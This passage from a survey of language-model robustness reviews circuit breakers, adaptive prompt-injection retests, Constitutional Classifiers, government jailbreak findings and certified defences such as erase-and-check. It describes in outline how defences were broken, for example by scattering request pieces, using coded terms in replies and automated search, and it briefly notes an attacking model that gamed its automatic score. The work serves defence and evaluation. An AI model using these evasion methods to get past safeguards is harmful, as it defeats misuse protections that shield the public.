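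The cosine is 1 when two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a state had only two numbers and the frozen copy's was (3, 4), an adjusted state of (4, 3) would give a cosine of 0.96, and (4, −3) would give 0. Because the term uses the maximum of the cosine and zero, turning the state beyond a right angle brings no further gain. The other term, the distance between the two copies' states on harmless text, preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. c₁ starts at its full value and c₂ at zero, and by the end both are at half that value.

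Zou and colleagues left the harmful requests out of many training examples and kept only the replies. Including the request would make a well-trained model start to refuse, putting it in a different internal state from the one that training needs to change.

Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic" because its training data contains no attacks. They tested it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with a language model judging the responses, using the plain requests and nine kinds of attack. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

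| Input | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarial training | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG suffix | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the request) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Attacker writes the reply's opening | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
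| Attacker changes the embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten inputs | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The models lost less than one per cent of their score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, but the share of ordinary requests that Llama-3 wrongly refused rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent.

The method needs examples of harmful output, though not of attacks. When the team trained on one category of harm, such as cybercrime, protection in other categories depended on how similar they were to it. The method covers only content that a model should never produce, so it can't help an image classifier, for which no label is harmful in itself. The team tested only single-turn conversations.

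Adversarial training, the main alternative, tends to protect a language model against the attack used in training but much less against others. The adversarially trained Mistral in the table was trained against GCG and resisted it slightly better than the version with circuit breakers, but PAIR succeeded 59.9 per cent of the time and TAP 68.7 per cent. Its MT-Bench score was 6.00, compared with 7.60 for the ordinary model, though it had also received less of the usual training. Because GCG is slow, developers of language models often train on attacks they already have. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that such training remains brittle when the examples cover too few strategies. Self-play, as in OpenAI's GPT-Red, can keep producing new attacks for training.

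### An early warning

Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the attack on embeddings with a different optimiser and a more meaningful starting text. These changes raised its success rate from 9.6 to 51.7 per cent on Llama-3 and from 15.7 to 57.2 per cent on Mistral. When they also checked 20 replies per request and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful, the rate reached 100 per cent on both models.

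This left open whether circuit breakers stop text attacks. The same method also broke every other open model tested, and chatbot users can't change embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler call the threat model unrealistically strong for closed models and recommend the attack mainly as a sanity check. If a defence appears to survive it, the attack was probably badly tuned.

### The twelve-defence retest

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a team that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked circuit breakers and eleven other defences with text alone. All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose some inputs, score the results, keep the promising ones and revise them. They ran the loop in four ways:

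- Gradients propose changes of tokens, as in GCG. The team used this on only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks and training rewards it for those that score well. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions for each target.
- In the search method, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the defended system.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

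The table compares earlier results, or results with a benchmark's fixed attacks, with those of the adaptive attacks.

| Group | Defence | What it does | Earlier or fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from real instructions | about 1% | over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | about 1% | over 95% |
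| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful replies | – | 96–98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Redirects internal states linked to harmful text | 3.8–9.8% | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Teaches the model to ignore instructions in data | near 0% | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same for agents | 2% | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 15% | 90% |
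| Filtering | PromptGuard | Same | 26% | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Same | 0% | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Same, as a commercial service | 28% | 90% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Tests whether an input stops a second model from repeating a secret key | near 0% | every case |
| Hidden checks | MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 23% | 76–95% |

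The team used different benchmarks and chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence, so the rows are not a ranking. The filter figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the MELON figures are for Llama-3.3 70B.

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find text that got past circuit breakers and drew harmful answers to every request tested. This contradicts the claim that the method works whatever the attack. The attacker did have one advantage over a chatbot's user, since its score included the probability the model assigned to the harmful answer. Nasr and colleagues also group circuit breakers with defences trained on known attacks, which doesn't fit Zou and colleagues' description of the method.

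The hidden checks failed once the attacker could plan around them. The search succeeded against MELON 76 per cent of the time even when the attacker didn't know about the defence. An attacker who knew the design could make the injected text have different effects in the two runs, and then succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

People did better than the search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This compares many people with a single run of a program, but the best participant who attempted all 29 also did slightly better, succeeding in 75 per cent.

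In one run, the attacking model learned to get a high automatic score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Why fixed test sets mislead

A fixed test set contains attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers of new models and defences have usually seen those attacks or similar ones, so a low success rate may only show that the system recognises them. The search results on AgentDojo show how little such a test can reveal.

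| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a defence, so even a useless defence would have had an attack success rate of zero. The well-known rise in attack success against prompting defences, from 1 per cent with fixed attacks to over 95 per cent with adaptive ones, also depends on the model. The 1 per cent for spotlighting comes from a model already trained to resist injections, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed attacks succeeded 28 per cent of the time.

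Spotlighting reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent over 80 cases, which doesn't quite support Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompting defences add no robustness. They expect a larger attack budget to close the gap, which is plausible but untested. The filters had a clearer drawback, since Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, down from 74 without it.

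People who work on images have seen this before. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) observed that other researchers had quickly found errors or gaps in the evaluations of most proposed defences.

Adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones partly because they make more attempts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested four defences on two models and found that success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points once the attacker could try again. On one of the models, Qwen, most of the rise remained when the attacker never saw the replies and so couldn't learn from them. The extra attempts must therefore explain most of the rise on Qwen.

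Researchers also use the word "adaptive" loosely. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports robustness to adaptive adversaries based on two tests. One added standard injection patterns to existing jailbreaks, and the other replaced words with synonyms to get past one component of the defence. Both tests are much weaker than one in which the attacker keeps revising the attack against the whole system.

### Does it matter how much an attack costs?

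Nasr and colleagues allowed attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Computer security has long assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors is not secure in the way that encryption is.

But few real attackers will spend a day on a cluster to get one harmful answer. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, as is the aim elsewhere in security. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their contest also gives the argument some support, because on one task MELON reduced the share of successful attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro with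 extended reasoning from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent.

Successful searches also typically needed fewer queries than the retest's budgets suggest. The median was 13 against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out failed searches, and each query also required work by a strong attacking model. Still, an increase from 13 queries to 46 won't deter many people.

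### Measuring risk against computation

The usual success rate treats all attempts as equally expensive. If one model complies at once and another refuses nine times before complying, both have a success rate of 100 per cent after ten attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations an attack needs. Running a model takes roughly

2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

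operations, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 trillion to process 250 tokens. Computing gradients costs about twice as much again. The total also includes any model that writes the attacks and the model that judges the replies.

A risk-compute curve plots the share of successful requests against the average computation spent. One way to summarise it is by the computation at which half the requests have succeeded. Another is by the average increase in risk per unit of computation, which is useful when the curve never reaches one half.

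The study covered ten models and three attacks: GCG, PAIR, and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates. The table gives some of the results on HarmBench, with computation in trillions of operations.

| Model | GCG, computation to 50% | Templates, computation to 50% | GCG, success after 10 steps | Templates, success after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 8 | 99% | 99% |
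| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 23 | 73% | 94% |
| Tulu3-8B, trained on example answers | not reached | 52 | 31% | 50% |
| Tulu3-8B, fully trained | 504 | 26 | 54% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 21 | 36% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 | 25 | 67% | 83% |

Using a larger model multiplied the effort needed for GCG by 20 but for the templates by only 2.8, so an attacker would use the templates. Tulu3 was most robust after learning from example answers, and later training stages weakened it. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B slightly increased the effort needed for the templates but greatly reduced it for GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's suffixes. Breaking the safety-trained model took about five times as much effort for harassment as for cybercrime.

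Attackers can also use a small model for the part of the attack that needs the most computation. Suffixes computed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15 per cent of requests to Qwen3-8B, and more computation didn't raise that rate.

"Not reached" means only that GCG did not reach one half within ten steps, and attackers usually run it for 500. The study also included no attacks adapted to a particular defence, so it probably overestimates the effort an attacker needs. Even so, the effort it measured was small. On a single graphics processor, GCG took 3 to 10 hours for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. PAIR and the templates took less than 20 seconds. Making attacks harder is a reasonable aim, but none of these models made them hard enough to deter an attacker with a graphics card.

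### Are the problems still well defined?

A program can check whether an injection worked, but success rates for jailbreaks depend on a judge's opinion of what counts as harmful. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one of several ways research on language models has become harder than research on images, which was already progressing slowly. An attack on an image classifier has a precise goal, which is to cause a wrong label, and a precise limit on how much the image can change. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and a jailbreak can be any text. Without a precise goal and limit, a defender can't prove much or search systematically for the worst case.

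Evaluation becomes circular when one language model has to judge another. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss everything the judge misses. Researchers also can't repeat an experiment on the same closed model, because developers update these models without notice.

Rando and colleagues also consider several objections, including that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than defending an image classifier. A classifier must output "cat" for cats and not for dogs, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Circuit breakers rest on much the same idea. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful question into harmless ones, so it is hard even to define what the model must never produce.

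Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case. They are also wary of relying on many layers of partly secret safeguards, which protect users but keep outsiders from testing the system thoroughly.

They recommend that researchers state their purpose. A paper that warns of a real danger can work with a vague notion of harm, but one that aims at scientific understanding should study a narrow problem with exact rules, like the small-perturbation problem for images. This division is sensible, though the image work shows that exact rules don't guarantee a solution.

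### Defences that have held up since

The retest left out defences such as CaMeL, which fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Several later tests suggest that rules enforced by ordinary software are harder to get around than a model's own judgement.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a program that checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permissions. A language model writes and updates the list, and the adaptive attack was designed to make that model permit a harmful action. On AgentDojo, injections succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent, 4.2 per cent with it, and 2.6 per cent with it when the attacker adapted. The adaptive attack may have done worse because its gentler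 wording was less effective on the agent.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The team tried a single handwritten attack on a small model, and their company builds security tools on the same principle. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45 to 27 per cent.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a longer test, in which an attacking program revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets placed in the model's instructions. Of nine defence configurations, every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The exception used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it, and let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits this task because the developer knows exactly what must not appear, but nobody can write a similar list of all harmful answers.

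*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a proved rule about which text may authorise actions with a defence that has only experimental support. No adaptive attack broke the rule, but only 12 were tried. The defence stopped 94 per cent of fixed attacks and did somewhat worse against adaptive ones.

Models have also become more robust, but how robust they appear depends on the attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's injection contest succeed against recent Gemini models. The team then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and build on one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the model take one specific, harmless action unrelated to the user's request. The actions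 were harmless so that a model couldn't pass the test just by recognising danger.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted attack through 150 queries in all 100 scenarios when older Gemini models ran the attacking agents. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the agents itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios through 150 queries and in 66 through the full 320. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in one scenario.

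Google's additional safeguards were off in those tests. In a smaller experiment on AgentDojo, the team left them on and attacked the older Gemini 3.6 Flash. An open-source adaptive attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios and the team's own attack in 6, with at most 25 queries for each.

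## Constitutional Classifiers: filters around a deployed model

Companies that offer a chatbot usually run other programs around the model, so an attacker has to get past those as well as the model's own refusals. The best documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check the user's messages and the model's replies and cut the exchange off if it looks dangerous. They have a narrower task than filters against prompt injection, which had to recognise any hidden instruction on any subject and failed badly when adaptive attackers retested them.

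In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. An untrained person trying to make such a weapon would need correct help with many steps and couldn't check the answers, so a jailbreak that worked on only one question in ten would be of little use.

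### From written rules to two classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, in ordinary language. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. Anthropic turns the list into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model that has never learned to refuse writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless replies.
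2. Other programs multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones, which join the training data.
4. The team trains one language model on this data to judge inputs and another to judge outputs, adding many ordinary texts so that the classifiers learn what to leave alone.

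If a new danger appears, the team can add a line to the list and generate new data.

The output classifier has to work while the user is already reading the reply. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and if the estimate exceeds a threshold, the reply stops there. With a threshold of 0.8 and estimates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the user would never see the third token. Write y for the label of the whole reply (1 if harmful) and p_t for the estimate after t tokens. Training minimises

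λ · L_next + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t),

where BCE is a standard penalty for a probability far from the right label, and L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which λ keeps at a modest weight. As training proceeds, p_t gradually changes from the estimate at token t to the highest estimate so far, because in use a single alarm ends the reply.

Each classifier can catch attacks that the other misses. A GCG suffix may cause the model to give a harmful answer, but the answer is still in plain text, so the output classifier can recognise it as harmful. An attacker could ask the model to encode its answer, so the input classifier is also trained to block requests to set up an encoding.

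### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to break it, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part. Their attacks were adaptive because they knew how the system was built and learned which of the answers they obtained had counted. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent over 3,000 hours in total. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

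The most successful participants mostly exploited the scoring. They asked a vaguer, harmless-looking version of the question, or got very long replies that happened to mention enough of the expected terms.

However, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version was trained to block chemical weapons information. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the model alone and less than 5 per cent of the time with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7 per cent more computation. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not on this version. The rise in refusals was also small partly because the classifiers covered only chemical weapons. With rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved classifiers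 wrongly stopped about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

On a sample of the participants' prompts, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent, and ordinary safety training only reduced this to 14 per cent. Adding the input classifier brought it down to 2 per cent, and using both classifiers brought it down to 0.5 per cent. The starting figure is low, probably because participants had disguised their questions so heavily that many were no longer requests for anything harmful.

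In February 2025 Anthropic opened a challenge to the public. This time people found one fully successful jailbreak in over 3,700 hours of attacks, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two weaknesses that further testing exposed, both caused by judging input and output separately. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a harmless text, so that the input classifier did not flag it. An attacker could also get the model to replace dangerous terms in its reply with innocent-sounding ones, which only someone who had read the prompt would understand.

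Disguises like these also make the model perform worse. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally, but 49 per cent under one such attack and 32.3 per cent under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the team, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance even less.

The first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but needed 50 per cent more computation than the old pair. The team offset this increase with a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. A false alarm from the small classifier only leads to a second check, so it can be set to flag exchanges more readily.

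The last change replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. While the model writes, it produces internal states anyway, and the probe simply multiplies these by a list of learned weights:

p(harmful) = σ(w·h + b).

Here h is the list of numbers from all the model's layers at the current token, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. (Circuit breakers use the same internal states, but change them instead of reading them.)

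A plain probe raises too many false alarms, so the team averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens during training to prevent one odd word from getting a reply flagged. They also gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Without this weighting, training would penalise the probe for giving a low score to the opening of a harmful reply, even when that opening is harmless.

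In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger exchange classifier, and the verdict combines both scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they did better than two separate classifiers.

| System | Computation (old pair = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
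| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A "high-risk" jailbreak gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight.

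The final system clearly uses less computation, by a factor of about 40 compared with the single exchange classifier. The evidence that it resists attacks better is weaker. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, and the one observed is not so far below that. The team also changed the questions and the payments between rounds. Refusals fell less than Cunningham and colleagues suggest by comparing 0.05 per cent with the 2025 paper's 0.38 per cent. Their own rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

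Some attackers are also stronger than the participants in a bounty programme. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Results from a government institute

UK AISI, which has tested the safeguards of several leading companies, says it has found jailbreaks for every model it tried. In its February post, it reports that an automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. On average, the replies contained 68 per cent of the technical details the graders were looking for in the attack on Constitutional Classifiers, and 75.6 per cent in the attack on OpenAI's classifier.

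The first figure includes extra work on the prompts, without which it was 25.5 per cent, so the two figures don't show that the companies' filters are about equally strong. The attack required far more skill and effort than most people could manage. It took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Each jailbreak took more than 600,000 queries, and for the OpenAI test, the institute used accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary account that set off the filter so often would probably have been closed.

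Improving a filter that judges one exchange at a time may not be enough, so the institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both added measures against this attack.

### Most of the requests a filter stops are harmless

Harmful requests are rare, which makes even a good filter's alarms unreliable. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly stops 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests:

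| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Stopped | 95 | about 1,000 | about 1,095 |

Of the 1,095 stopped requests, 95 (8.7 per cent) are harmful, so about eleven in twelve come from users who did nothing wrong.

Catching more harmful requests would hardly raise the share of stopped requests that are harmful. Even if the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, that share would be only 9 per cent. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the filter wrongly stopped 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, about one stopped request in six would be harmful, compared with one in 41 at 0.38 per cent. Because harmful requests are so rare, there is also reason not to ban someone after a single alarm. Repeated alarms from one account are much stronger evidence, unless the account belongs to someone whose legitimate work regularly sets off the filter, such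 as a toxicologist.

### Fable 5 and the cost of caution

Anthropic shifted this balance under pressure with Claude Fable 5. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which by Anthropic's count blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Fable 5 passes requests it can't answer to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a false alarm is less annoying than it would be if the user got a flat refusal.

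Anthropic describes the extra blocking as a deliberate "safety margin". The classifiers should always stop requests for ransomware and always allow debugging. Work such as writing exploits falls between the two, since attackers and paid security testers both do it. Fable 5 blocks that work too, because the classifier can't distinguish attackers from testers. It also blocks a large fraction of milder requests that resemble such work.

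A month later, however, the same company loosened its biology safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

The June episode also showed that companies and governments had no common way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much an attacker gains beyond what existing tools offer, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any tool could find it, would count as serious. The same output today would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

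### What filters can't do

A filter only covers the topics its developers chose. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for instance, don't cover fraud and scams unless malware is involved, though other filters cover some of these cases. Even within a topic, someone can break a harmful project into questions that are each harmless on their own.

Filters also don't protect a model whose weights people can download. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out a probe as easily as a separate classifier. Circuit breakers come with the weights, but the user can retrain the weights.

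Bans and monitoring matter a great deal because attackers can keep trying. Rewording a request 20 times may achieve nothing if the filter recognises the subject, but an attacker who finds a gap can use it repeatedly until somebody notices.

Despite these limits, such filters have made jailbreaks on a few dangerous topics take much more time and effort to find, which the models' own training had not done. Whether that is enough depends on what the model behind the filter can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risk of someone using AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing in the same essay, on 30 November, that Anthropic had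 paused general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which he wrote were not yet good enough for more capable models.

This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which he announced at the same time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards, security, monitoring and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others.

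## Certificates for language models: what can be proved so far

The evidence for Constitutional Classifiers is empirical. Researchers have also produced some certificates for language models, but they cover narrow regions, and most of the guarantees apply to a classifier's label rather than a chatbot's reply.

### Why the methods for images don't carry over

Every point in the regions that CROWN covers is an image. A verifier can treat text the same way by working with embeddings, but Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, note that hardly any of the points around an embedded sentence correspond to a sentence. They call this the embedding gap. Smaller regions were easier to verify but contained fewer real sentences.

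Drawing the region around several rewordings of a sentence improved both, but sentences that are close in the embedding space can still differ in meaning. In one example, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the system is one. The language model Vicuna reworded this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the reworded sentence lies inside the region, proving that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the region also proves that it misclassifies that sentence. Researchers have not agreed on a measure of distance in meaning that would exclude such sentences.

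Chatbots add two more difficulties. A digit classifier has ten possible answers, but a chatbot with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token replies. A verifier also needs an exact property to prove, and "harmful" has no formal definition, as Rando and colleagues pointed out.

Researchers have therefore turned to changes they can count. The attacker may replace a few words, make a limited number of edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions), or add a string of limited length.

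### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for defending against attacks like GCG, which leave a harmful request intact and add a suffix. The method needs a safety filter, which labels a text harmful or safe, and a maximum suffix length d.

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what is left. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
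3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose an attacker adds six tokens to a harmful request, and d is 20. The sixth deletion leaves exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, it also flags it here, whatever the six tokens were and however the attacker found them. For a request P and any suffix α of at most d tokens,

Pr[erase-and-check flags P + α] ≥ Pr[the filter flags P].

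The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's ordinary detection rate on plain harmful requests, so it can be measured without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92 per cent on AdvBench's 520 requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the team trained for the job, it was 100 per cent on 120 requests the model had not been trained on. Without the deletions, a version of GCG aimed at DistilBERT reduced its detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens.

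A filter that flagged every prompt would also get a perfect certificate, so how a filter handles harmless prompts matters just as much. With d = 20, erase-and-check passed 97 per cent of the harmless test prompts using Llama 2 and 98 per cent using DistilBERT. But ChatGPT wrote these prompts, which averaged about 14 tokens and covered subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie. Longer prompts, or harmless questions about dangerous subjects, would be a harder test.

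Erase-and-check can certify longer suffixes than randomized smoothing could with the same filter. Smoothing takes a majority vote, and Kumar and colleagues show that a vote over the same shortened prompts could certify a suffix of at most d/2 tokens, or 10 when d is 20. The limit is often lower, because a harmful request may no longer look harmful once it loses its last few words. Erase-and-check needs the filter to flag only one version, which is workable because people have little reason to disguise a harmless prompt as a harmful one.

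The cost depends on where the added tokens may stand. For d = 20 and a prompt of 100 tokens, including the added ones, the counts are:

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

The first count is the full prompt plus 20 shortened ones. For the second, a block of k tokens can start in 101 − k places. Adding these up for k from 1 to 20 gives 1,810, and the full prompt adds one more. The third is the number of ways to choose up to 20 tokens out of 100. Checking them all at a million per second would take about 22 million years. Kumar and colleagues tested up to six scattered tokens, which took 28 seconds per short prompt.

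More checks also give the filter more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If each check had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would wrongly flag about 2 per cent of harmless prompts, and 1,811 checks about 84 per cent. Real errors overlap, so the increase is smaller. DistilBERT still passed more than 98 per cent of short harmless prompts when the block could be anywhere, probably because its training included harmless prompts with pieces missing.

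*JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, describes erase-and-check as apparently the most solid of the defences it compared. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), an attack that combines a long written prompt with random search succeeded on 78 to 93 per cent of requests to four undefended models, and on 8 to 25 per cent when the models used erase-and-check. The certificate for 20 added tokens doesn't cover that attack. GCG still succeeded 17 per cent of the time on Vicuna with erase-and-check, which is consistent with the guarantee when the filter fails to flag the request without any added tokens.

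Some published guarantees rest on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM runs a model on several copies of a prompt, each with random characters changed, and takes a majority vote. As Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) explain in *Breaking the Assumptions*, SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only if changing a certain number of characters in the adversarial suffix always defeats the attack. GCG's suffixes were fragile in this way, but an attacker could search for one that still works after those changes.

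### Smoothing by deleting words

An attacker trying to evade a spam filter has to keep most of the message, so a limit on the number of edits is more realistic for spam filters than for jailbreaks. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) certifies text classifiers against a limited number of edits. The method makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes each word with a fixed probability (80 to 95 per cent in the paper's tests), classifies what is left of each copy and takes the most common label.

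A changed word can affect only the copies in which it survives. If an attacker substitutes r words, all of them disappear from a share pʳ of the copies, and those copies are the same as they would have been without the attack. Each label's share of the vote can therefore move by at most 1 − pʳ. The top label stays ahead if its lead is more than twice that, which gives the certified number of edits

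r = ⌊log_p(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2)⌋.

Here μ₁ is a lower limit on the top label's share, and μ₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's. The brackets mean rounding down. Huang and colleagues prove that the same formula covers insertions and deletions. The guarantee is statistical, as it is for images, and here it holds with 95 per cent confidence.

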